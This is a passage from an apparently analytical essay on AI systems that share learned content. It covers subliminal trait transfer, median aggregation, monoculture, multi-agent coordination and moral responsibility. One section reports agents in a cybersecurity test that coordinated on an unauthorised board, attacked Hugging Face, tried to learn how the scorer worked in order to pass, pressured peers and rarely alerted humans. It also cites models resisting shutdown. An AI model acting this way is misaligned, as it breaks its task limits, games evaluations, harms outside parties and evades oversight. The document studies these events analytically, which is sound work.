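| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start makes a very large difference here, but it isn't strictly necessary. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language.

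A shared start no longer gave students an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as in the distillation Hinton describes, instead of from finished lists. In a further test with larger models, the trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, and leaving these names out of training greatly reduced the effect. Much of what passed on was therefore less hidden than in the number lists.

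Robots in a fleet usually start from the same weights, and number lists transmit traits most between models that do. A manufacturer that trains new robots on the output of old ones therefore can't rely on filtering that output to keep out an unwanted habit. Testing only for the known habit isn't enough either, because Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a similar trait instead of the teacher's. Inspecting the trained model may be more promising, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the student's adapter without the training data.

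### One bad update among five

Machines can also spread obvious errors. A robot with a broken sensor may compute an enormous update, and if the group takes the mean of all updates, as in federated averaging, every robot gets part of it. To limit this, the group can use the median, which is the middle value when the updates are sorted, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The table compares these methods for a single weight and five robots.

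| Updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 100 | 20.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the second row, one robot sends 100 instead of 0.30, and the mean rises a hundredfold. If it sent a million, the mean would be about 200,000, while the median would still be 0.20. A faulty low value, however extreme, would lower the median only to 0.15. As long as fewer than half the robots are faulty, the median stays within the range of the correct updates.

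This protection has a drawback when working machines differ. In the third row, four robots work on dry floors and need no change, while the fifth has learned to handle a wet ramp. The median discards what the fifth robot has learned, in this round and every later one. The server can't tell from the numbers alone whether a robot has a rare skill or a broken sensor.

Taking the median of each weight can discard everything a group has learned, even when nobody is in a minority. Suppose three robots each learn a different skill, and each skill changes a different weight, so the updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every weight is 0, so the group learns nothing, whereas the mean would keep a third of each change.

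A server can take medians within groups of robots that do similar work, but each group then needs enough working members to outnumber the faulty ones. The server can also test each update on known examples before accepting it. Both methods require each robot's separate update, which over-the-air computation doesn't provide. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean helps against correlated errors, because if all the robots have the same flaw, the middle value has it too.

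### Resilience and diversity

Soltoggio and colleagues predict that a decentralised group of machines that share skills will fail less catastrophically than one central model in charge of a large system. They also expect machines that learn independently to have more varied skills and policies.

Critics of uniform AI, which they often call "algorithmic monoculture", fear that sharing removes this variety. According to Begin and colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm. Others worry about people whom every decision-maker rejects for the same reason. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of the applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen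 language model, about 20% got none.

Uniformity can have benefits too. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that a shared algorithm can leave applicants better off on average, because firms still hire about as many people and the applicants who get offers have more of them to choose from.

The two sides are mostly concerned with different kinds of failure. Copying a skill to more robots better protects the group if one burns out, but it also spreads any flaw in the skill. Tieman and Markou draw on ecology to explain that having many parts that do the same job protects a system only if the parts respond differently to the same disturbance. A thousand copies of a skill provide plenty of spares, but they all respond in nearly the same way.

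Keeping several variants of a skill changes the odds. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, independently of the others, and 1,000 robots are divided equally among the variants.

| Variants | Robots with each | Chance that at least one variant fails | Chance that all robots fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | Practically none |

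The expected number of failures is ten in every row, so variants only replace a rare total breakdown with more frequent partial ones. This is better for ambulances, because losing all of them at once is much worse than losing a tenth of them ten times, but it hardly matters for robot lawnmowers.

The table is optimistic because it assumes that flaws are independent. The measurements on language models show that using separate developers doesn't guarantee this. Variety also reduces accuracy if the alternatives are worse. In the Colombian test, the best model alone gave fewer wrong answers than the vote of all 15.

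How often the machines share also matters. Suppose one robot learns a skill with a flaw that takes ten days to show. If the robots exchange skills daily, all of them may have the flaw before anyone notices. If they exchange every 30 days and the robot learns the skill at a random time between exchanges, there is a two-thirds chance that someone notices before the next exchange. But a good skill then has to wait 15 days on average. Waiting also doesn't help with a flaw that appears once in 10,000 trips, which might take years to show up in a single robot. A large fleet with the same skill would find the flaw much sooner, and could then share the correction just as fast.

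The rule for choosing what to share can reduce variety without anyone intending it. In the mask system of Nath and colleagues, a machine that asks for help takes the best performer's mask. If one mask does well in ordinary conditions but fails on ice, most of the group may adopt it before winter. Soltoggio and colleagues mention a system in which machines keep local skills alongside the shared ones. A robot that kept its old way of driving could return to it when the roads froze, if it recognised in time that the shared one was failing.

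## How groups of machines come to act together

Machines act together when what each one does fits what the others are doing, as when robots clear a fallen tree. A thousand robots that skid on the same icy bend have made the same mistake without acting together. Machines can coordinate in three ways: a controller can assign each machine its part, the machines can settle their parts by exchanging messages, or copies of one program can reason alike and make matching choices without any messages.

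### A controller that hands out the work

The robots that merged under a brain unit took their orders from one place. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRAMA*, describe a controller for agents that do chores in a simulated home, where some may drop out or join partway through. For every agent and every chore, the controller computes

score = a × availability − b × distance

where a and b set how much each part counts. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total score, giving no agent more than two chores.

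Suppose two equally available robots must each take one of two jobs, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. Robot A is 1 metre from the kitchen and 2 metres from the hall, and robot B is 3 metres from the kitchen and 8 metres from the hall. If each went to the nearest job, both would go to the kitchen. Sending A to the kitchen and B to the hall takes 9 metres of travel in total, while swapping them takes 5. Neither robot could find the shorter plan by knowing only its own distances.

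The controller also ranks the other agents as backups for each chore. The first backup monitors regular signals from the agent doing the chore and takes over if the signals stop. The next backup monitors the first. Zhao and colleagues report a gain in efficiency over earlier methods, but they give it as 7% in their abstract and 17% in their introduction.

The researchers also tested CoELA, a system whose agents coordinate by sending each other messages. Three agents needed 70.5 steps on average, four needed 55.0 and five needed 52.3. The fifth agent saved fewer than 3 steps, while the rate of conflicts nearly doubled, from 0.088 to 0.173. The researchers adapted CoELA to their own test, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the pattern is plausible because each extra agent is one more for the others to avoid.

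The two methods can be combined. In *Networked AI*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose that agents learn from exchanges with their neighbours while a separate layer limits how much each agent may change, so that the group stays stable.

### Two copies and two doors

Machines can also coordinate without exchanging messages, which is the least familiar of the three methods. Suppose two copies of a model that cannot communicate must pick the same one of two doors. If both get the same input and follow a fixed rule, they will always match, because the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same result. If each tosses a fair coin instead, they will match half the time.

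Language models often fall in between, because they choose their words partly at random. If each copy independently picks the left door with probability p, then

chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

If two copies choose independently between two doors, and each has a 90% chance of picking a particular one, they pick the same door 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82). Ten such copies would all pick the same door only about 35% of the time, so a strong shared leaning is much less reliable for a large group than for a pair.

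Whether the copies coordinate depends as much on their input as on the rule they follow. If they stand on opposite sides of the wall and both choose the door on their left, they end up at different doors. Painting one door red would help if both copies treated the colour as a reason to choose it.

Being alike is a handicap when machines need to do different things. Two identical robots that meet at a narrow doorway may both wait, or both drive forward and block each other. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go, exactly one goes in half of the attempts, so they need two attempts on average. Giving the robots different numbers and letting the lower-numbered one go first solves the problem on the first attempt.

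When copies make the same choice, they may do so only because they run the same program, or because each expects the other to choose as it does. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by telling one copy that its partner is a completely different model. If the copy's choice changes, it depends on what the copy expects of its partner. If it doesn't change, the shared program is enough to explain the match.

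### Conventions without a leader

Machines can reach agreement by exchanging messages, even when nobody is in charge. Ashery and colleagues tested this with groups of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Their experiments build on the naming game, in which two agents meet, each proposes a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. Each agent remembers its past meetings and uses them to guess what its next partner will say.

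The groups settled on a shared name without a leader. They could also develop a collective preference for certain names even when the individual models showed none. A minority of agents that always used a different name could then overturn the convention.

A simple rule shows why the size of the minority matters. In a large group where everyone says A, each ordinary agent adopts whichever name most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of the group starts to say B and never changes, an ordinary agent has about a 10% chance of hearing B at least three times in its next five meetings. The agents that do so switch to B, which raises its share from 25% to about 33%. After five more meetings, about 20% of the ordinary agents say B, and its share reaches 40%. The process speeds up until everyone says B. With a minority of 15%, however, the share of B stops rising at about 20%. The tipping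 point under this rule is about 16.5%.

A different memory or rule would move the tipping point, so no single figure holds for every group. Ashery and colleagues cite controlled experiments with people that support a threshold of 25%. In studies outside the laboratory, the threshold ranges from 0.3% for some changes in language and society to 30 to 40% for gender conventions in company leadership.

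### Information that no member has

The members of a group can agree on a name without complementing one another. To test whether members complement one another, Christoph Riedl used information decomposition, which separates synergy from redundancy. Suppose two lights go on and off at random, and a bell rings when exactly one of them is on. Seeing one light doesn't help you predict the bell, but you can predict it from both together, which is synergy. If the lights always match and the bell rings when they are on, seeing either light is enough, which is redundancy. A measure like Φ, which subtracts the information in the parts from the information in the whole, can't separate the two because they cancel each other out.

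In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl had groups of agents play a guessing game without sending messages and with only a little feedback on how the group was doing. Some groups got plain instructions. In a second set, each agent had a persona. In a third, Riedl gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the other agents might do.

An invented game shows how personas could help agents coordinate. Two agents must name numbers that add up to 10, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Both start at 3, so the total is 6. If each raises its number by 4, the total becomes 14, and if each then lowers it by 4, the total returns to 6. Identical agents could repeat this forever. If their personas lead one agent to keep its number and the other to adjust by 4, the total goes from 6 to 10 in one step.

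According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the plain groups had strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), meaning that each was more strongly linked to success when there was more of the other. The 2026 paper concludes that performance improves only when both are present, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Riedl controlled the instructions but not how much synergy and redundancy each group developed, so something else about the successful groups could explain part of the link.

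The finding suggests that a group is likely to beat a single model when its members pursue the same goal but contribute different things. The models that voted on Colombian law shared a goal, but they all did the same job.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

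The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them came across a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR warns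 that these agents may have overstated how coordinated the group was. METR's statements about what an agent believed or wanted rely on the reasoning text the agent wrote before acting.

### Who joined, and why they understood each other

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. They differed from the rest mainly in their situation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many of them were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

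OpenAI trains its models to work with one another through an official tool. It later found that the research model had occasionally improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was switched off during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. Because the copies had the same weights, they all had this tendency when the test began.

Their similarity also seems to have helped them understand each other. The first message on the board used only a handful of words to ask for ideas about a technical obstacle, and other agents often responded sensibly to messages that seemed too short to understand. METR suggests that they could fill in the context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

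So reasoning alike played a part, but it couldn't have told a thousand agents which of them should do what.

### How roles and customs spread

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research and divided it into projects. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

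It had less power than the controller in *DRAMA*, because the other agents could ignore it. It contributed some assignments to the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led the attack.

Some customs spread without a coordinator. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Five hours after that, another agent working on the same task started using the second mailbox. A third mailbox appeared later that day, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected and copied it. By 13 July, more than 19,000 messages on the board involved mailboxes. As in the naming game, agents adopted what they found others doing, though a mailbox is also useful in itself, unlike the game's interchangeable names.

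The agents also marked shared files and tasks with words such as "owner", "hold" and "veto". In one case, a file that only its owner was supposed to change went missing, and the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a spare copy considered how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The system worked less well when an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work.

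After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Sacrifices for the group

Some agents on the board seemed to put a shared goal ahead of their own results. They ran experiments that could give the others information but might ruin their own tasks. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them.

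One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own chances were already gone and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead. METR couldn't confirm that it did. In another case, the agent that had first proposed a certain kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

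Many of the volunteers thought they were bound to fail anyway, so they had nothing to lose by helping, which makes their sacrifices weaker evidence of a common aim. Still, they had nothing to gain either, and METR found that agents usually shared their discoveries freely. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators didn't notice agents using others' work without contributing.

### Why they joined the attack

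Early on 11 July, an agent reported that it could obtain data from Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in.

METR had its analysis agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason for joining that appeared in it. The table gives the most relevant ones.

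| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Resources that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to get a pass from it anyway, and looked for material at Hugging Face that might show how it worked. This was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

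OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons, and a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. METR's account fits better with the fact that many agents were already convinced their tasks had no solution, but METR's investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

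Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because the same news gave them the same reason to, just as shoppers turn up when a shop announces a sale. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful to post.

### Who objected

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third considered writing to the owner of a dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent complied.

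Such limits were rare. More often, an agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. The others' behaviour became a reason to join, as it does when a new convention passes its tipping point in a group. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some took their concerns to the board instead, where most of the agents reading them were copies of the same model.

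### Better than one agent, and wrong together

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest examples are the experiments at the end of an agent's run. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scorer at that moment, but the rest of the group can if the agent has arranged for a message to reach them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, though, and METR can't say how much of their cooperation helped and how much was a distraction.

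Much of that work rested on a mistake. The agents had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI didn't use one. The agents already had a shortcut to the right answers and could have passed by submitting them.

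Their messages helped spread the error. The founder passed it on to the main coordinator, which then based its assignments on it. Asking more agents would hardly have helped, because most had the same weights and relied on the same paper.

The group was better at correcting mistakes it could test quickly. The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and one early theory was that a shortage of memory caused this. Agents dropped the theory when others reported resets with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the next wave of resets from very little evidence, others soon pointed out that the wave hadn't come. The group couldn't correct its belief about the scorer this way, because an agent that submitted the supposedly forbidden answer would no longer be running to report that it had passed.

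### What changed hands

METR sorted the posts of 7 to 13 July by type. Some fragments of files remained unsorted.

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

About half of these posts shared information or ideas, and only 5% were explicitly about coordination, though some of the requests were probably assignments too. Most of the files were compressed archives, and the others included program code, structured data and plain text.

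None of this is known to have been learned content. The notes and instructions were only messages. The agents wrote the code as a tool, and running it didn't change their weights. The investigators decoded 4,489 files but inspected far fewer, so they don't know what every archive contained. The agents split their files into about a million fragments, and the two that METR prints hold about 180 characters each, or 135 bytes of data. If the rest are similar, the files total about 140 megabytes, which is smaller than an adapter with 100 million weights. A smaller adapter would have fitted, but METR reports no sign that an agent sent or loaded one.

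The board could preserve what the agents had worked out even though their weights stayed the same. A later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages.

### One agent, a crowd or a team

The rush to join the attack looks like the behaviour of a crowd of similar agents. They had the same weights, were stuck on similar tasks and reacted alike to the same news. An observer who had studied one closely could have predicted fairly well what the rest would do.

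That description doesn't fit the handover of the founder's notes, the division of work into projects or the experiments by volunteers. In those cases, what one agent did depended on what another had asked for, promised or forbidden, as in a team. The team was loose because agents came and went, coordinators competed for attention and nobody could enforce a veto.

The case for calling the whole group one agent is weaker. In List's terms, the case is that the group had a belief about the scorer, aimed to deceive it, and acted on both. But nearly every member had the same belief and aim, so attributing them to the group adds little to the explanation. The group also had no single point of control and no single memory, since each agent knew only what it had read.

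Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. By then, all eleven of the agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. The next day, another agent was coordinating much of what remained. This suggests that other agents could take over the coordinating roles, as people can in a team. The fall in activity doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because many of the agents they had been directing stopped as well.

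## Moral responsibility when no single machine decided

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could at least identify agents that had proposed, led or joined it. Machines that share learned content can also cause harm without proposing anything or exchanging messages. If someone is hurt this way, it may be hard to find any human or machine that chose what happened.

### Three harmless habits

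Suppose a hospital, a hotel and a warehouse own delivery robots of the same model. The robots keep learning as they work, and every week the manufacturer's server combines updates from all three sites and sends the new weights to every robot. At first, a robot turning a corner detects a kneeling person 3 metres away and needs 1 metre to stop, so it has 2 metres to spare.

Hospital staff step aside for the robots, so the robots there learn to drive faster. At the hotel, most of the low shapes on the camera are reflections in the shiny floors, so the robots learn to ignore a low shape until it has appeared in several images in a row. The warehouse robots learn to take corners tightly, which saves time but means they see what is around the corner later.

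| Habit | Where robots learned it | Margin lost | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving faster | Hospital | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| Waiting to confirm low shapes | Hotel | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |
| Taking corners tightly | Warehouse | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| All three together | Nowhere | 2.3 m | −0.3 m |

The habits depend on different weights, so the server adds the three updates in full instead of averaging them. With any two of the habits, a robot would still stop with at least 40 centimetres to spare, but with all three it stops 30 centimetres too late. One evening a hospital robot turns a corner, hits a visitor who is kneeling to tie her shoe, and breaks her wrist. The manufacturer had tested each update separately, and the robot had stopped in time in every test.

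### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to examine what each person did.

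Under the usual test, which Thompson (2014) sets out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their actions or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. All three owners helped cause the visitor's injury, since the robot would have stopped in time if any one of their updates had been missing. But none of them knew what the other two owners' robots had learned, so each can plead ignorance.

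Software had this problem long before robots shared what they learned. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on machine learning, draws on Helen Nissenbaum's analysis of "many hands" in computing, where a company may have no one responsible for all the decisions behind a program. In machine learning, the people who define a task may also leave others to choose the model and training method. The thesis adds that blame can even shift to the users who get hurt, if they took part in development. When the hospital's nurses stepped aside, they taught the robots to drive faster. If a robot had hit a nurse, someone could have argued that she was partly to blame because she had helped train it.

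### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) describes a difficulty that can arise with a single machine and a single manufacturer. He argues that people deserve blame only for what they control, and that control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer passes control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

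A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robotic pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer did not program it to gallop. The accident does not prove that the manufacturer built the pet badly, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Having an expert supervise every machine would not solve the problem either, because many of these machines are useful for working where no expert is available or where a person would react too slowly.

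List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something with only minimal agency does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. For example, a porter who rushed round the corner and knocked the visitor over would clearly be to blame, so there is a gap if a robot does the same and nobody is fully to blame.

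List thinks responsibility gaps are possible, but he denies that unpredictability alone excuses the manufacturer. A manufacturer may know that about one trip in a million ends in a collision without being able to predict which robot will hit whom. Matthias dismisses such figures because they can't rule out errors. But they can show that someone knowingly accepted the risk of such accidents, even if they don't explain why a particular robot hit a particular visitor. Matthias himself accepts that a company might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings.

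*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that systems of many interacting agents can have both problems at once. Sharing learned content combines the problems even when the machines never interact. Like the pet, the hospital's robot learned its dangerous behaviour, but the learning took place in three buildings. An investigator who had followed that robot all year would have seen only one of the three habits develop. The excuses also support each other, because the manufacturer can blame what happened at the owners' sites, and each owner can reply that its own robots were safe until the manufacturer combined the updates.

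### Blaming those who chose the arrangement

The case against the manufacturer does not depend on whether it foresaw this particular accident. The manufacturer decided that the robots would learn at work, that every robot would receive what the others had learned, and that its engineers would test the updates one at a time. Two safe drugs can be dangerous together, and engineers should expect the same of changes to a control system. Thompson similarly argues that executives can't plead ignorance merely because they didn't foresee a particular subordinate's mistake. Some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should take precautions against them.

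The hospital also bears some responsibility. List holds that people can be responsible for an AI system's actions if they knowingly operate it, authorise its use or design it. The hospital authorised the robots and accepted weekly changes to how they drove, and it could have insisted on a speed limit near corners.

The argument is weaker if the manufacturer was more careful. Suppose it had tested the combined network in 500 situations, but never with a kneeling person just beyond a corner and the robot at full speed. If a situation has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, so some will remain untested. A manufacturer that chose its tests sensibly might deserve little blame, even though the visitor suffered the same broken wrist.

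List compares designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults. This comparison understates the manufacturer's responsibility, because the manufacturer sends its robots new weights every week and can change their behavior much faster than parents can change a grown child's habits.

### Dividing the blame among the owners

Perhaps the three owners should share the blame, since each contributed to the accident and benefited from what the other owners' robots had learned. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that ordinary people distribute responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. It also mentions Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for a system because they are morally entangled with it.

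Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also defend the search for individual responsibility. They were responding to Philip Pettit, who described a "problem of no hands", where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. They think such conclusions are reached too quickly and stem mainly from a problem of method. The example of the three owners seems to support their view, because each owner's part in the accident is easy to identify once someone has the records.

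The size of each share is less clear. If we divide responsibility by the margin lost, the hospital and the warehouse would each get about 35% and the hotel 30%. If we count them equally because the accident required all three updates, each would get a third. If the robots had started with a margin of only 1.4 metres, any two habits would have been enough to cause the accident. Each owner could then truthfully claim that it would have happened without its robots, but that would hardly mean that none of them contributed.

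All these figures measure causes rather than fault, so they are more useful for dividing a bill than for assigning blame. Ignoring reflections was sensible in the hotel, and the hotel could not have known that the same habit would be dangerous elsewhere. It may not be at fault at all, even though it supplied about 30% of the cause. With 3,000 owners, each share would also be too small to give anyone a reason to change anything.

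### Blaming the robots as a group

When a group does harm, the blame its members deserve may add up to much less than the harm seems to warrant. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List argues that the company itself could have been held to account, and in his chapter on group responsibility he maintains that a group's responsibility doesn't reduce to that of its members.

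The same reasoning seems to fit the robots. The dangerous behaviour came about only when the server combined what the robots had learned, so no single site produced it. Blaming the group would place the fault where it arose, without exaggerating what any owner did wrong.

But a group doesn't deserve blame merely because nobody else does. As List points out, we don't blame a hurricane for damage that no human caused. He says a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, have the information it needs, and control its choices. The delivery robots fail the first condition, because their network only turns camera images into movements. They also don't meet the weaker conditions for being a group agent, since each robot just makes its own deliveries.

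The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer, since some of them judged the attack to be wrong. But they made these judgements individually, and the group had no procedure for deciding together what was permissible.

### Punishing something that can be copied

Even if a future group of machines met List's conditions, punishing it would be difficult. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with the twins Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did and give Betty all her money before anyone can seize it. To deter the twins, a court would have to punish Betty in the first case and both of them in the second.

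Punishing copies of a model requires knowing whether they share the same aims. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more strongly after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. They take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the models may equally have been reacting to the word "never".

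Even with the right target, an operator could undo or confuse the punishment in ways that have no close human parallel:

- **Copying:** The operator deletes the network that did the harm, then starts an identical one from a backup.
- **Resetting:** The operator restores the weights from before the harm. The group is now harmless, but it also has no trace of what it did.
- **Merging:** The operator averages the guilty network with an innocent one, and it is unclear whether the result deserves half the punishment, all of it or none.

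Correcting machines is much easier than punishing them. An engineer could retrain the robots to take corners wider, test the new weights and send them to all three sites overnight. The engineer could do this without blaming the robots, just as a mechanic can repair brakes without blaming the car.

Arbel and colleagues reply that punishment needs only to work as an incentive. Capable AI agents already adjust their plans to costs and obstacles, so they should also adjust to legal penalties, whether or not they are conscious. That is plausible for an agent that manages a budget and can learn about the penalty, but it doesn't apply to a delivery robot whose network doesn't factor in money.

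### How far the comparison with companies goes

Defenders of collective blame can reply that companies raise many of the same puzzles. A company can replace all its staff, merge with a competitor or move its money to a subsidiary, and nobody can put it in prison. We hold companies responsible anyway, because they have continuing names, property and obligations. A company that takes over another usually takes on its debts. A group of machines could in principle have its own account and a rule about who inherits its obligations after a merger.

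The comparison between companies and groups of machines is weakest where companies depend on people. When a court fines a ferry company, its managers may feel ashamed, and its shareholders lose money and can demand new managers. Christian List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation manages to respond to moral reasons, so machines might do it without human members. That may be right, but every organisation known to do it relies on people.

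Thompson doubts that blaming only the organisation works well even for companies. The members still suffer many of the consequences, and they are either all blamed or all excused, whatever each of them did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* likewise asks how we can blame a group for what a few members caused without being unjust to the rest. Resetting a whole group of machines could be unfair to their owners, even though it presumably doesn't hurt the innocent robots. The hotel would lose its robots for a week although its own update was sensible, and unlike a company's shareholders, it had no vote on how the group was run.

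A manufacturer might also welcome blaming the robots, because it would draw attention away from its own decisions. To prevent this, List proposes allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take it over. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral demands too much, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring responsibility works only if ordinary principles of group responsibility already justify it. So even if a contract made the manufacturer answerable for the visitor's injury, there would still need to be a reason to hold the manufacturer responsible rather than the hospital.

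### Nobody to blame, but someone to pay

Some harms may be nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the philosopher John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can be desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices.

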